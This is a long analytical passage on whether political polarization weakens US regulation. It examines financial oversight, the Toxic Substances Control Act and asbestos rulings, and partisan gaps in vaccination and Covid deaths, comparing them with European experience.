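Banking is hard to regulate even without political conflict, and Nolan McCarty builds on this point in *Complexity, capacity, and capture*, a 2013 book chapter. After the crisis, some reformers wanted to break up large banks or ban risky products, while their opponents wanted little more than an end to bailouts. Dodd-Frank took a middle course, leaving the industry mostly intact and giving regulators more power to supervise it. This can work only if regulators understand the industry. In a complex field the firms hold most of the knowledge, so a Congress too divided to build expertise of its own or in its agencies ends up relying on what the firms know. As a result, the rules favor the industry even without bribery.

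Suppose the right capital requirement is 10 percent, but only the banks know it. A regulator working alone typically misses by three points, too high or too low. The banks propose 8 percent. The regulator suspects that the figure is too low but can't tell by how much, so it can't correct for the difference. Accepting 8 percent means an error of two points, less than its typical three, so even a conscientious regulator may accept. With enough good analysts to cut its typical error to one point, it would do better to reject anything below 9 percent. The banks can therefore lower the requirement only by about as much as the regulator would typically miss on its own, and that margin grows with each analyst who leaves.

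The argument that polarization erodes regulatory capacity fits some financial regulators better than others. Congress sets the budgets of the SEC and the CFTC every year, so a divided Congress can leave them underfunded. The Federal Reserve funds itself, and its own leaders let supervision shrink while the banks grew. Examiners had found the weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but did not press hard enough to get them fixed, so a shortage of information was not the main problem there.

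### How financial regulators vote and enforce

*The Partisanship of Financial Regulators*, by Engelberg, Henriksson and colleagues, measures partisanship by searching regulators' speeches from 1930 to 2019 for phrases that one party in Congress uses much more than the other, such as "red tape" and "climate change". Partisanship among SEC commissioners peaked in the 2010s, mainly because more partisan commissioners replaced less partisan ones. Dissenting votes also increased, disproportionately along party lines, according to Miller (2023), who described the research for Washington University's business school. Federal Reserve governors stayed relatively nonpartisan throughout, though the data end in 2019, the year of the board's split vote on bank categories.

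Party also seems to affect individual cases. Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura (2026), in *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators*, matched 4,500 SEC attorneys to voter files and donations and found four Democrats for every Republican, under every president from 1996 to 2023. When the supervising attorney and the defendant leaned toward different parties, sanctions were higher by $10.7 million, or 42 percent of the average sanction, and the SEC was 3 percentage points less likely to drop the case. Attorneys didn't seem to choose their defendants by politics. The stock market had also reacted about equally badly to the first news of a case whether or not the two leaned toward the same party, which suggests that the misconduct was equally serious. The researchers can't rule out some hidden difference between the cases, and think any bias may be unconscious.

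Pay explains part of the partisan imbalance among SEC attorneys. When the agency raised salaries by more than 30 percent in 2001–2002, Republican attorneys became much less likely to leave, while Democrats' behavior changed less. Higher pay might therefore make the agency's staff more politically balanced as well as more expert.

The evidence on the commissioners is more mixed. Simon Business School's *Partisan regulatory actions* reports that the SEC investigated companies more often when their politics differed from the commissioners', but was no more likely to bring an enforcement action. According to Chen and colleagues, the same research found higher penalties for companies whose politics differed from the commission's. None of these studies shows that enforcement weakened overall as the parties moved apart.

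### Consumer protection and bank capital since 2021

Party conflict is easiest to see at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Before it opened in 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would block any director until Congress changed the bureau's structure, and it had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. Confirmation delays have grown longer over the past century, and Barber and McCarty cite research that found polarization to be the main cause.

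The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau became active again under Biden, after a quieter period that began when Mick Mulvaney took over in 2017. In 2025, the Trump administration dropped several of the bureau's large cases and tried to cut its staff from about 1,700 to about 200. The legal fight over the staff cuts continued into 2026. Although the bureau is funded outside the annual budget process, Republicans also lowered the limit on its funding by almost half through reconciliation, which required no Democratic votes.

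Congress can also get around the Senate's 60-vote threshold through the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber cancel a recent rule if the president agrees. The agency may not issue a substantially similar rule afterwards. Republicans used the act against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's limits on forced arbitration in 2017, with the vice president breaking a tie in the Senate, and against its cap on overdraft fees in 2025. Congress has no equivalent shortcut for passing a rule, so when it is polarized it can remove protections more easily than add them.

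Lobbying and party politics are harder to separate in the case of bank capital. In 2023, regulators proposed rules based on the international Basel III agreement that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent. The banks ran television advertisements against the plan, and in September 2024 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, offered to cut the increase to 9 percent for the biggest banks. The regulators had not finished the rules when the presidency changed hands. By late 2025, according to its *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2025), the Federal Reserve was reviewing its leverage ratios, stress tests, surcharge for the largest banks and the Basel III rules at the same time. The banks won the first concession under a Democratic president, and the election gave them a chance to win much more.

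The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership* describes a letter in which Democratic senators also asked about reports that Bowman pressured or removed bank examiners after executives complained to her. If the reports are true, examiners have a new reason for the caution that Starling criticized.

### A bipartisan law on a new technology

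A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to keep it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. If holders doubt the promise, they can all try to sell at once, like depositors in a bank run. This happened to TerraUSD in May 2022, and investors lost about $40 billion on it and a linked currency.

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to back each token with a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, and to publish their reserves every month. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in early May, partly because the president's family had its own stablecoin business. In this case the 60-vote threshold led to compromise instead of gridlock, as Democrats negotiated changes and 18 of them voted for the bill in June.

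The stablecoin law is encouraging evidence that a polarized Congress can regulate a new technology before it causes a national crisis, but the industry wanted this law. Clear federal rules would make stablecoins more respectable, and crypto companies had spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. The president signed the law 38 months after TerraUSD collapsed, a longer wait than the one for Dodd-Frank. Congress gave regulators one year to write most of the rules, an ambitious deadline judging by Dodd-Frank's record.

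### Polarization, lobbying or complexity

A rough test of how much polarization contributed to an outcome is whether the outcome changes with the party in power. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's enforcement, the Financial Stability Oversight Council's list of risky firms and the official explanation of Silicon Valley Bank's failure all changed when the presidency did. Lobbying can't easily account for those reversals, because the banks lobby every administration, but polarization changes how willing officials are to listen to them.

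The missed deadlines do not show an effect of polarization, since they accumulated under a single president and for reasons that European regulators would recognize. Neither does the 2018 threshold, because the bill won 17 Senate votes from the other side, which is better evidence of regional banks' influence than of party conflict. Supervision at Silicon Valley Bank is a mixed case. Trump's appointees introduced the softer policy, but examiners had rated the bank's management satisfactory since 2017 and kept missing the danger under Biden.

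Bank supervision can fail without a deep party divide. Credit Suisse collapsed nine days after Silicon Valley Bank, even though Switzerland's main parties govern together. Britain and the European Union have postponed parts of Basel III, partly to avoid putting their banks at a disadvantage while the United States delayed. American polarization can therefore slow regulation in countries that don't share it.

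## Chemical regulation since 1976

American chemical law fits poorly with the argument that polarization blocks regulation. The main statute nearly stopped working in 1991, when the parties in Congress still overlapped ideologically, and Congress rewrote it in 2016, after that overlap had disappeared.

### Old chemicals, new chemicals and the burden of proof

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to cover industrial chemicals, which the laws on food, drugs and pesticides left out. About 62,000 were already on the market, and companies could keep selling them without showing that they were safe. EPA could require tests, but it had to write a full rule each time, and it first needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that exposure to it was substantial. As a result, EPA often couldn't require tests of chemicals that nobody had studied.

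A company had to notify EPA before making a new chemical, but didn't have to run safety tests first. According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), the company could start production after 90 days unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. A chemical could therefore go on sale because its reviewer was too overworked to act.

Restricting a chemical already in use was harder. EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable even after weighing the costs, then choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave enough protection. Courts required "substantial evidence" for this, a stricter test than most agency rules face.

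### The asbestos ban

EPA worked on asbestos, which causes lung cancer, for ten years, and in July 1989 it banned most products containing it. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out most of the ban. EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, but the judges also wanted estimates for the options in between, such as warning labels. Without them, EPA couldn't show that a ban was the least burdensome choice. Comparing five possible measures for each of 30 products, for example, would require 150 estimates of costs and benefits, and manufacturers could challenge any of them.

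The judges also objected to the cost. By EPA's own figures, the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and prevent about seven deaths over 13 years, or roughly $30 million to $40 million per life. Nakayama (1992) defended the ruling as a check on wasteful regulation, since giving up a useful substance has drawbacks too. That argument is fair for roof coatings but weaker as a general rule for chemicals, because the harm is often hardest to quantify where nobody has required tests.

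Only fragments of the ban survived, mainly a prohibition on new uses, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*.

### Twenty-five years of disuse

Rothschild (2024) recounts that EPA did not try to ban another chemical under the 1976 act in the years that followed, and that the act became known as a dead letter. Ten years of work had failed to justify a ban on asbestos, one of the best-documented carcinogens, so EPA had little reason to spend ten more on a substance with weaker evidence against it.

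Congress could have changed the test but did not. This resembles policy drift, except that the law had been weakened by a court rather than by economic change. Polarization doesn't explain the first years of inaction, because Democrats controlled both chambers until 1995 and the presidency from 1993. The industry was content with the law, and few voters had heard of it.

Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a series of reform bills from 2005, none of which became law. In May 2013, days before he died, he agreed on a compromise with David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican with close ties to the chemical industry. The House passed the final version in May 2016 by 403 votes to 12, and the Senate then passed it without a recorded vote. President Obama signed it that June, in an election year, with Republicans in control of both chambers.

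### Did state laws force the deal?

The usual explanation for the chemical industry's support for reform is that states had begun to regulate chemicals themselves, and companies preferred one national standard to many. The industry's main trade association, the American Chemistry Council, came out for reform in 2009, shortly after California, Washington and Maine had passed new chemical laws. But the dates alone can't separate the effect of state laws from that of two other pressures. A strict European law that took effect in 2007 already required large companies to produce safety data to sell there, and retailers were starting to refuse some ingredients.

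The content of the negotiations is better evidence. If companies mainly wanted relief from state laws, they should have fought hardest over preemption, a national law's power to displace state ones. Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA’s Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reports that preemption was strongly debated in 2016. European rules and retailers' demands can't explain that debate, since neither gave companies a reason to limit California's power to regulate.

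A similar deal followed within weeks. Vermont's requirement to label genetically modified food took effect on July 1, 2016, and Congress replaced it with a milder national one before the end of the month. About 20 states have passed general privacy laws, and technology companies have asked for a national standard for years, but Congress hasn't passed one. Differing state laws make companies want a federal law, but the other side also has to gain something for one to pass.

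The chemicals bill gave both sides something, as a simple example with invented values shows.

| | Value to chemical companies | Value to supporters of stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger federal program | −3 | +5 |
| Limits on state laws | +4 | −3 |
| Both together | +1 | +2 |

Neither half could pass alone, because each would leave one side worse off. The package works because the existing federal program was so weak that supporters of stricter rules valued improving it highly. If the improvement were worth only 2 to them, the package would leave them worse off by 1 and they would refuse it. California's representatives have viewed national privacy bills in roughly that way. The pivotal-politics model leaves out trades like this one.

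The limits on state laws were narrower than the industry had wanted. States kept the restrictions they had adopted before April 22, 2016, and could go on using older laws such as California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about carcinogens. Once EPA clears or restricts a particular use of a chemical, states generally can't restrict that use for the same risk. States also can't add restrictions on a high-priority chemical while EPA is evaluating it, but this pause ends when EPA publishes its evaluation or misses the deadline for it.

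If EPA is late, the companies lose their protection from state regulation, which should give them a reason to support a well-staffed agency. The threat has been mild so far. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government reported that EPA had missed a deadline, which opened more than a dozen chemicals to state regulation, but that few states had rules for them.

### Carrying out the 2016 law

The new law dropped the "least burdensome" test. EPA now decides whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and considers cost only when it chooses the remedy. It can order tests without writing a rule, and it must decide on every new chemical before production starts. It must keep at least 20 high-priority chemicals under evaluation at any time. EPA has three years to complete each evaluation, with a possible six-month extension, and must issue a final rule within two years of finding an unreasonable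 risk.

EPA has missed most of these deadlines. GAO found that EPA finished the first step for the initial ten chemicals on time, then missed every later deadline but one. EPA began evaluating 20 more chemicals in December 2019. By the end of June 2026 it had completed only ten of those evaluations and was under a court order to finish the rest by December 31 (Duvall, Carra and colleagues, *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, 2026). It was still issuing draft evaluations in October (Bergeson, *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane*, 2026).

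Even if the EPA met its deadlines, it would evaluate few of the roughly 42,000 chemicals that GAO counted in active use in 2022. At 20 every three years, evaluating them all would take more than 6,000 years. Most probably don't need a full evaluation, but which ones the EPA chooses matters more than how fast it evaluates them.

EPA is also late in reviewing new chemicals. From 2017 to 2022, it typically finished fewer than 10 percent of reviews within the required 90 days. On June 1, 2026, it had a backlog of 571 submissions, down from 584 in January. Companies filed 192 notices and 242 exemption requests in the 2024 fiscal year, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), so the backlog exceeds a year's submissions. Of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed, 16 reported delays, and some said the delays gave older chemicals an advantage over new ones. GAO didn't choose a representative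 sample or check the claims about lost business. Slow reviews make people less safe if the older chemical is more dangerous than the new one.

EPA missed deadlines under presidents of both parties, so the lateness isn't a direct effect of polarization. The agency blames a shortage of staff, and GAO adds that it had no long-term plan for hiring and keeping the people it needed. Congress gave EPA a much bigger job in 2016 but did not give it a workforce to match. Biden's appointees complained that the first Trump administration had never asked for one.

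### Asbestos and two solvents

The restrictions changed more than the deadlines did when a new president took office. The table tracks chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still import, and methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers and degreasers that has killed workers who breathed its fumes in enclosed spaces.

| Administration | Chrysotile asbestos | Methylene chloride |
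|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | Found an unreasonable risk in 16 of 32 uses (2020) | Banned paint strippers for consumers (2019) and found an unreasonable risk in 47 of 53 uses (2020) |
| Biden | Banned the remaining uses, with up to 12 years for some plants to comply (2024) | Banned 40 of 53 uses and set strict limits for the other 13 (2024) |
| Trump, second term | Announced a review of the ban, then dropped the idea three weeks later (2025) | Declined to defend parts of the rule in court (2025), and judges struck it down (2026) |

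The parties disagreed less about the dangers of methylene chloride than about how to regulate it. Trump's EPA found a risk in more uses of the chemical than Biden's EPA later banned. But the Trump EPA's 2019 ban on paint strippers containing it left out workers, whom an Obama-era proposal had covered.

The administrations also disagreed about whether to judge each use of a chemical separately, as Trump's EPA did, or to issue a single finding for the whole chemical, as Biden's EPA did. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down most of the asbestos ban, rejected the single finding. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, reports that the judges also faulted EPA for assuming that workers wear no protective equipment, and for not justifying an eight-hour exposure limit of 2 parts per million when the workplace safety agency allows 25. The new administration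 had already chosen not to defend some of the disputed policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025), so a change of president may have weakened the rule before the court decided the case.

The new law kept the requirement for substantial evidence, and the ruling shows how much that requirement can still matter. In *The East Fork Decision*, Lynn Bergeson (2026), a lawyer whose firm advises chemical companies, expects the ruling to have far-reaching effects on later rules. The Ninth Circuit pushed the other way in May 2026, when it sent back a rule on a flame retardant because EPA hadn't justified leaving some sources of exposure unregulated, such as recycled articles and wastewater.

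Trichloroethylene, another degreasing solvent, is a clearer case of policy reversal, because companies that use it have faced a change of direction under each new president since 2017. Obama's EPA proposed partial bans in its last weeks, Trump's shelved them, and Biden's banned the chemical entirely in December 2024. The second Trump administration asked a court to pause the lawsuits over the ban while it reconsidered the rule's exemptions. The court refused in February 2026, and in May EPA postponed the conditions attached to those exemptions until the litigation ends.

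*What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, by Marrapese, Watson and Amick, credits the 2016 law with nationwide bans on many uses of hazardous solvents and chrysotile asbestos. Their case is weaker now that the methylene chloride rule is no longer in effect. The asbestos ban is also under challenge, and the Fifth Circuit heard the manufacturers' case in June 2026.

### Fees and scientists

The 2016 law lets EPA charge companies for part of the cost of its reviews, and the fee for a full evaluation is now about $4.3 million. That authority was due to end on September 30, 2026. Bergeson (2026) reports in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* that Congress extended it only to December 11 and put off wider changes to the law because the midterm elections were near.

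Delays also cost EPA money. Companies owe the first half of the fee 180 days after EPA settles the scope of an evaluation. EPA designated five more chemicals for evaluation in December 2024 but had not settled the scope of any of them by the end of June 2026, so it can't collect those fees without a longer extension.

The politics of the law have changed since 2016. Republicans on the House and Senate committees drafted bills that combined the fee renewal with other changes to the law, and Democrats gave both drafts what Duvall and colleagues call a "chilly reception". In August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to stop EPA from delaying a reporting rule on PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals". Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican to support the attempt (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

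The bargaining example helps explain the change. In 2016 the law was so weak that supporters of stricter rules would give up a lot to replace it. They now have a law they mostly want to keep, so the industry has less to offer them. The industry complains that the law is slow and stifles innovation, according to The New Lede's *EPA delays reporting requirements for health-harming chemicals* (2026). The parties still cooperate where nobody loses. In September 2026 a Democrat and a Republican introduced a House bill to write EPA's voluntary Safer Choice labeling program into law (Bergeson, *Companion Bill to Senate Safer Choice Program Authorization Act Introduced*, 2026).

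Democrats won both chambers in November. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees, because they raise revenue, but would probably leave the rest of the law alone.

The administration has also been cutting staff. In July 2025 EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, whose scientists estimated how toxic particular chemicals are. EPA said a new science office would take over essential work, and it moved about 130 experts to reviews of pesticides and new chemicals. In April 2026 it proposed cutting about 61 full-time positions from the workforce for the chemicals law.

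This choice favors reviews of new chemicals, which companies are waiting for. A new chemical can't go on sale until EPA has reviewed it, so its maker wants more reviewers. An existing chemical stays on sale until EPA restricts it, and its maker has little reason to want the research that a restriction requires.

### A popular law that expired

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a program that began in 2007, required about 3,200 plants holding dangerous chemicals to guard against theft and attack. Federal officials inspected the plants and checked the names of people with access to sensitive areas against a terrorist watchlist. The industry supported the program. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years.

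The Senate was about to leave for its summer recess and could pass the bill in time only if no senator objected. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, arguing that Congress should first examine whether the program duplicated others. The program lapsed on July 28, and two years later Congress still hadn't revived it.

Party polarization didn't cause this directly, since the parties agreed. One senator can't defeat a bill that 60 support, but he can make the leaders spend days of floor time on it. Leaders rarely do that for an obscure program, particularly when party-line nominations take up so much of the Senate's time. Polarization may therefore have contributed by making floor time scarce.

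The plant-security law's expiry date did more damage than the objection. Most of EPA's powers over chemicals have no end date and continue when Congress does nothing, but the plant-security program and the chemical fees needed a new vote to survive. The law expired without Congress carrying out the review that the expiry date was meant to prompt.

### Europe's rules and Europe's delays

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 and puts the burden of proof on companies. Anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year must register it with data on its hazards, and the required data increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Companies can't sell a chemical they haven't registered. The rule covers old chemicals as well as new ones, and companies have registered more than 20,000 substances.

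REACH registrations aren't comparable with EPA's short list of finished evaluations, because companies write the registrations for their own products and the authorities check only some of them in depth. In 2018 Germany's risk assessment institute reported that about a third of the registrations it examined for high-volume chemicals didn't meet the requirements. REACH has produced far more data than the American law, but not nearly as many judgments about what is safe.

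In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel argues that the United States regulated many health and environmental risks more strictly than Europe until about 1990, and that Europe then became stricter. He attributes the change partly to European voters' alarm over food scandals such as mad cow disease. He also argues that polarization turned Republicans against new regulation, while European center-right parties often supported it. Finally, he argues that American courts and officials came to demand more proof of harm, while the EU adopted the precautionary principle, which lets governments act before the evidence is complete.

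The burden of proof on EPA best explains the limits of US chemical regulation. Congress imposed that burden in 1976, and a court ruling on asbestos increased it in 1991, before the parties had fully polarized. The EU agreed in 1999 to ban asbestos, and the ban covered all member states by 2005. Polarization could help explain why Congress took so long to respond to the ruling, but the bipartisan 2016 vote to reform the law makes even that uncertain.

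In *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), Jonathan Wiener and colleagues dispute Vogel's general pattern. They argue that evidence like his relies on prominent cases, and that across a broad sample of risks Europe became only slightly more precautionary than the United States, with each side stricter about different dangers. Chemicals are among the cases that fit Vogel's account best, so they are poor evidence that it holds for other risks.

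REACH has also been slow. The European Commission has three months to prepare a decision on whether a company may keep using one of the most hazardous substances, but the EU's ombudsman found in 2024 that it took 14.5 months on average. The Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH and planned to propose the changes in 2022, but it had not proposed them by the end of 2025. In January 2023, five European countries proposed restricting thousands of PFAS, and the expert committees were still reviewing the proposal three years later.

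Chemical regulation in Europe also runs years late, even though the EU has no Senate filibuster and no president who replaces the heads of its chemicals agency. Some of the American delay therefore probably comes from the work itself, which involves thousands of substances and disputes with companies over the evidence on the profitable ones. These difficulties don't explain the American reversals on trichloroethylene as well, because a change of government in one member state doesn't undo an EU restriction.

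## Pandemic response and public compliance

During a pandemic, the most important rules depend on millions of people staying home, wearing masks or getting vaccinated, and no agency has enough inspectors to check on everyone. If one party's supporters reject such a rule, it can fail even when the legislature and the agencies have done their jobs.

The United States ranked first of 195 countries for pandemic preparedness before Covid appeared, and it had an early and ample supply of vaccines. Yet it ranked 66th in the share of residents who completed their first course of vaccination, according to *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023).

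A partisan gap in vaccination can keep an outbreak going even when average coverage is high enough to stop it. Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine blocks transmission completely. The outbreak shrinks once more than two-thirds of people are immune. If two parties have equal numbers of supporters, and 90 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other are vaccinated, average coverage is 70 percent. If everyone mixes freely, each case leads to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new cases and the outbreak dies out. But if people meet only supporters of their own party, each case leads to 0.3 new cases in the first group and 1.5 in the second, where the outbreak keeps growing. Real societies fall somewhere between the two. Covid vaccines prevented deaths much better than infections, so refusing one was most dangerous for the person who refused.

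### Party cues

Most people cannot judge a vaccine trial for themselves, so they look to leaders they trust. Those leaders sent conflicting messages about COVID-19 vaccines. *The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors in predicting a shift* recounts that in 2020 President Trump championed vaccine development, while prominent Democrats asked whether he would sacrifice safety to announce a vaccine before the election. Trump got vaccinated in January 2021 without publicizing it.

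In *Endorsements vs. information* (2025), Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues tested such signals in ten experiments with 85,191 Americans. In October 2020 they asked people whether they would take a safe, free vaccine, and told some of them who had endorsed it. About two-thirds said yes when the question named no endorser. Naming Trump cut that by 9 percentage points on average, because willingness fell more among Democrats than it rose among strong Republicans. Naming Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised it by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

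By the spring of 2021, endorsements from President Biden and Barack Obama each lowered willingness to get vaccinated by about 10 points among people who were still unvaccinated, including Democrats. Plain information did better. Telling vaccinated people about the coming winter surge and the benefits of a booster raised their intention to get one by more than 8 points, about equally in both parties. These results are survey answers, and some respondents would not have followed through.

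Trump's endorsement could still help with his own voters. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele et al., 2021) reports a randomized test with 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched a video of him endorsing the vaccine were 85 percent more likely than a control group to answer yes rather than no when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. A party leader's endorsement can therefore persuade supporters even if it puts off opponents.

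### From dislike to distrust

Affective polarization (dislike of the other party's supporters) seems to matter for trust separately from party membership. This is hard to show, because a fight over a pandemic can itself make people dislike each other more. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020), in *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs*, avoided this problem because they happened to have measured dislike of the other party in the summer of 2019, before Covid. They questioned the same people again in April 2020, asking a random half to rate President Trump's response to the virus and the other half to rate the United States' response, on a scale from 1 to 4. The table gives their model's predicted ratings for people with the least and the most dislike of the other party.

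| | Trump's response | The United States' response |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, least dislike | 1.96 | 2.42 |
| Democrats, most dislike | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| Republicans, least dislike | 1.94 | 1.31 |
| Republicans, most dislike | 3.14 | 3.11 |

People with little dislike of the other party rated the president and the country differently. Those with the most dislike gave both nearly the same rating, and the two parties' ratings were about two points apart. These people will hear a health agency that speaks for the whole country as speaking for the president's party.

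The timing rules out the pandemic as the cause of the dislike, but some other trait, such as a strong interest in politics, could make people both dislike the other party and see everything in partisan terms. The experiment also measured opinions, and someone who thinks the government is doing badly may still wear a mask.

*Politics in Public Health* compares daily vaccination of people over 65 in American counties before and after Biden took office. In the month after the inauguration, each extra percentage point of Trump's margin over Biden was associated with about 0.9 percent less vaccination than before. This fits the earlier finding that people who voted against the sitting president are less likely to follow federal vaccination advice. But the rollout was also changing that month, which could account for part of the shift. Many of the first doses went to nursing homes, where uptake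 depended less on individuals seeking out a shot.

### What people did

Over the first 13 months of the pandemic, Republicans reported 6.6 contacts a day and Democrats 5.3, according to *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics*. Among those with contacts, 55 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats wore masks. By May 2021, 57 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats said they were vaccinated. Independents wore masks about as often as Republicans, so party loyalty can't fully explain these differences.

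The direction of the compliance gap depends on what leaders say. *Exploring the influence of electoral political orientation on health outcomes* reports that Italian provinces with more support for the far right complied less with distancing rules, while those with more support for the Five Star Movement, which was in government, complied more. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro played down the virus. Lima, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality*, found that municipalities that had voted more heavily for him had higher peaks in excess deaths. His supporters may have endangered themselves by following their government's lead.

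### The nine studies in the systematic review

These results compare supporters of different parties, but they don't measure whether compliance gets worse as the parties move apart, which is the claim at issue. Ipekci, Filsinger and colleagues (2025) looked for studies that measure this in *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They searched 12 databases up to November 2024 and screened 2,021 articles, and two people independently checked each one. They read 148 in full and kept nine. Of the rest, 73 didn't measure polarization at all, and 31 measured only which party people belonged to. They also left out studies based solely on social media, because those measure polarization in ways that can't be compared with surveys.

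| Where and when | How researchers measured polarization | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 165 European regions, 2020 | Trust gap between government supporters and others; distance between parties | No clear link between the trust gap and deaths; weak evidence for party distance |
| 24 US states, 2020 | Dislike of the other party | Among people whose party did not hold the governorship, polarized ones took more precautions |
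| United States, 2019–2020 | Dislike of the other party | More polarized Republicans worried less and supported fewer measures, but behavior did not differ |
| United States, 2021 | Perceived polarization | Republicans were less willing than Democrats to be vaccinated, especially among the highly polarized |
| United States, 2021 | Distance from the state's average ideology; dislike | Less vaccination with greater distance; no link with dislike |
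| 26 EU countries, 2020 | Combined index | Lower vaccination |
| 23 European countries, 2020 | Index of party polarization | Lower vaccination |
| Austria, 2020–2022 | Dislike between supporters and opponents of vaccination | More support for restricting unvaccinated people |
| Greece, 2022 | Dislike of other parties | Supporters of compulsory vaccination were less polarized |

All four vaccination studies found at least some link between polarization on policy and lower vaccine uptake or intention to get vaccinated. The results for partisan dislike are mixed, and in one American study polarized people were more careful.

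Ipekci and colleagues found only "some evidence" of an association. All nine studies are cross-sectional (they compare people or places without following them over time), so they can't show whether polarization lowered vaccination or arguments over vaccination polarized people. The reviewers rated the risk of selection bias as high or unclear in six of the nine, and no study reported how many people it had invited to take part. Only one measured deaths. None covered Africa, Asia, Latin America or Oceania.

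### Trust and deaths in Europe

The one study of deaths, *Uncooperative society, uncooperative politics or both* (Charron, Lapuente and Rodríguez-Pose, 2022), compared deaths in 165 regions of 20 European countries during the first 27 weeks of 2020 with the average for the same weeks of the previous five years. Deaths rose by about 60 percent in Madrid and fell by nearly 8 percent in part of Lithuania. Most of the variation was between regions of the same country, so national policy can't explain all of it.

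Low trust had the most robust link with excess deaths. Excess mortality was 5.4 percentage points lower in regions where residents' trust in their parliament was one point higher on a scale from 1 to 10, after allowing for life expectancy, population density, hospital beds and other differences. The difference was the same size for trust in other people, and both links held when the researchers included the two kinds of trust in the same analysis.

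The evidence was weaker for polarized trust, the gap in trust between government supporters and everyone else. Its link with deaths was not statistically significant, though it came close (p = 0.06) when the researchers also controlled for trust in other people. A country where everyone moderately distrusts the government may therefore do worse than one where half the people trust it and half don't.

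Polarization between the parties in regional parliaments mattered even less. Neither their distance on the left-right scale nor their distance on social questions was linked to deaths. Division over European integration was, but the direction of the link is unclear. Charron and colleagues write that more division went with more deaths, while the negative coefficients in their results table would mean fewer.

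The first wave is also a difficult test of the effect of distrust. The virus reached northern Italy and Madrid before most people knew to be careful, and there was no vaccine to accept or refuse. Distrust may have had more effect later. Other evidence supports a role for trust. *In trust we trust* (Zaki, Nicoli and colleagues, 2022) found that it influenced how well strict measures held down deaths in 27 European countries.

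### Deaths among Republican and Democratic voters

The closest study of party and deaths in the United States is *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, by Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023). They matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to 2017 voter files. They used the deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people in each county, party and age group would have died without a pandemic. They then compared excess deaths among Republicans and Democrats of the same age, in the same state and week.

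| | Republicans | Democrats | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before all adults could get a vaccine | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| After all adults could get one | 25.8% | 18.1% | +7.7 points |

Before April 2021, the adjusted difference in excess death rates between Republicans and Democrats was too small to distinguish from zero. Afterwards, the rate was 43 percent higher among Republicans. The difference was largest in counties with low vaccination rates and very small in those with the highest. The timing of the change is the best evidence that refusing vaccines caused deaths, because a fixed difference between the two groups would also have appeared earlier.

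The result has several weaknesses. The gap was mainly in Ohio, and Florida had no significant difference over the whole pandemic period. Florida records the party a voter registers with, but in Ohio the researchers had to use the primary elections people had voted in, which probably picks out more committed partisans. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. The data didn't include causes of death or individual vaccination status, and the researchers couldn't adjust for income, race or illness. *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, their earlier working paper, reported a gap of 10.4 points after vaccines arrived, so the estimate depends partly on the method.

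### Separating party from place and health

The first difficulty in comparing Covid outcomes by party is geography. The virus arrived through big cities with international airports, which mostly vote Democratic. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* describes how Democratic-leaning counties suffered first, then Republican counties with large Hispanic and Black populations, and, from October 2020, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules. A study that stopped in May 2020 would have wrongly attributed the worse outcomes to Democratic partisanship.

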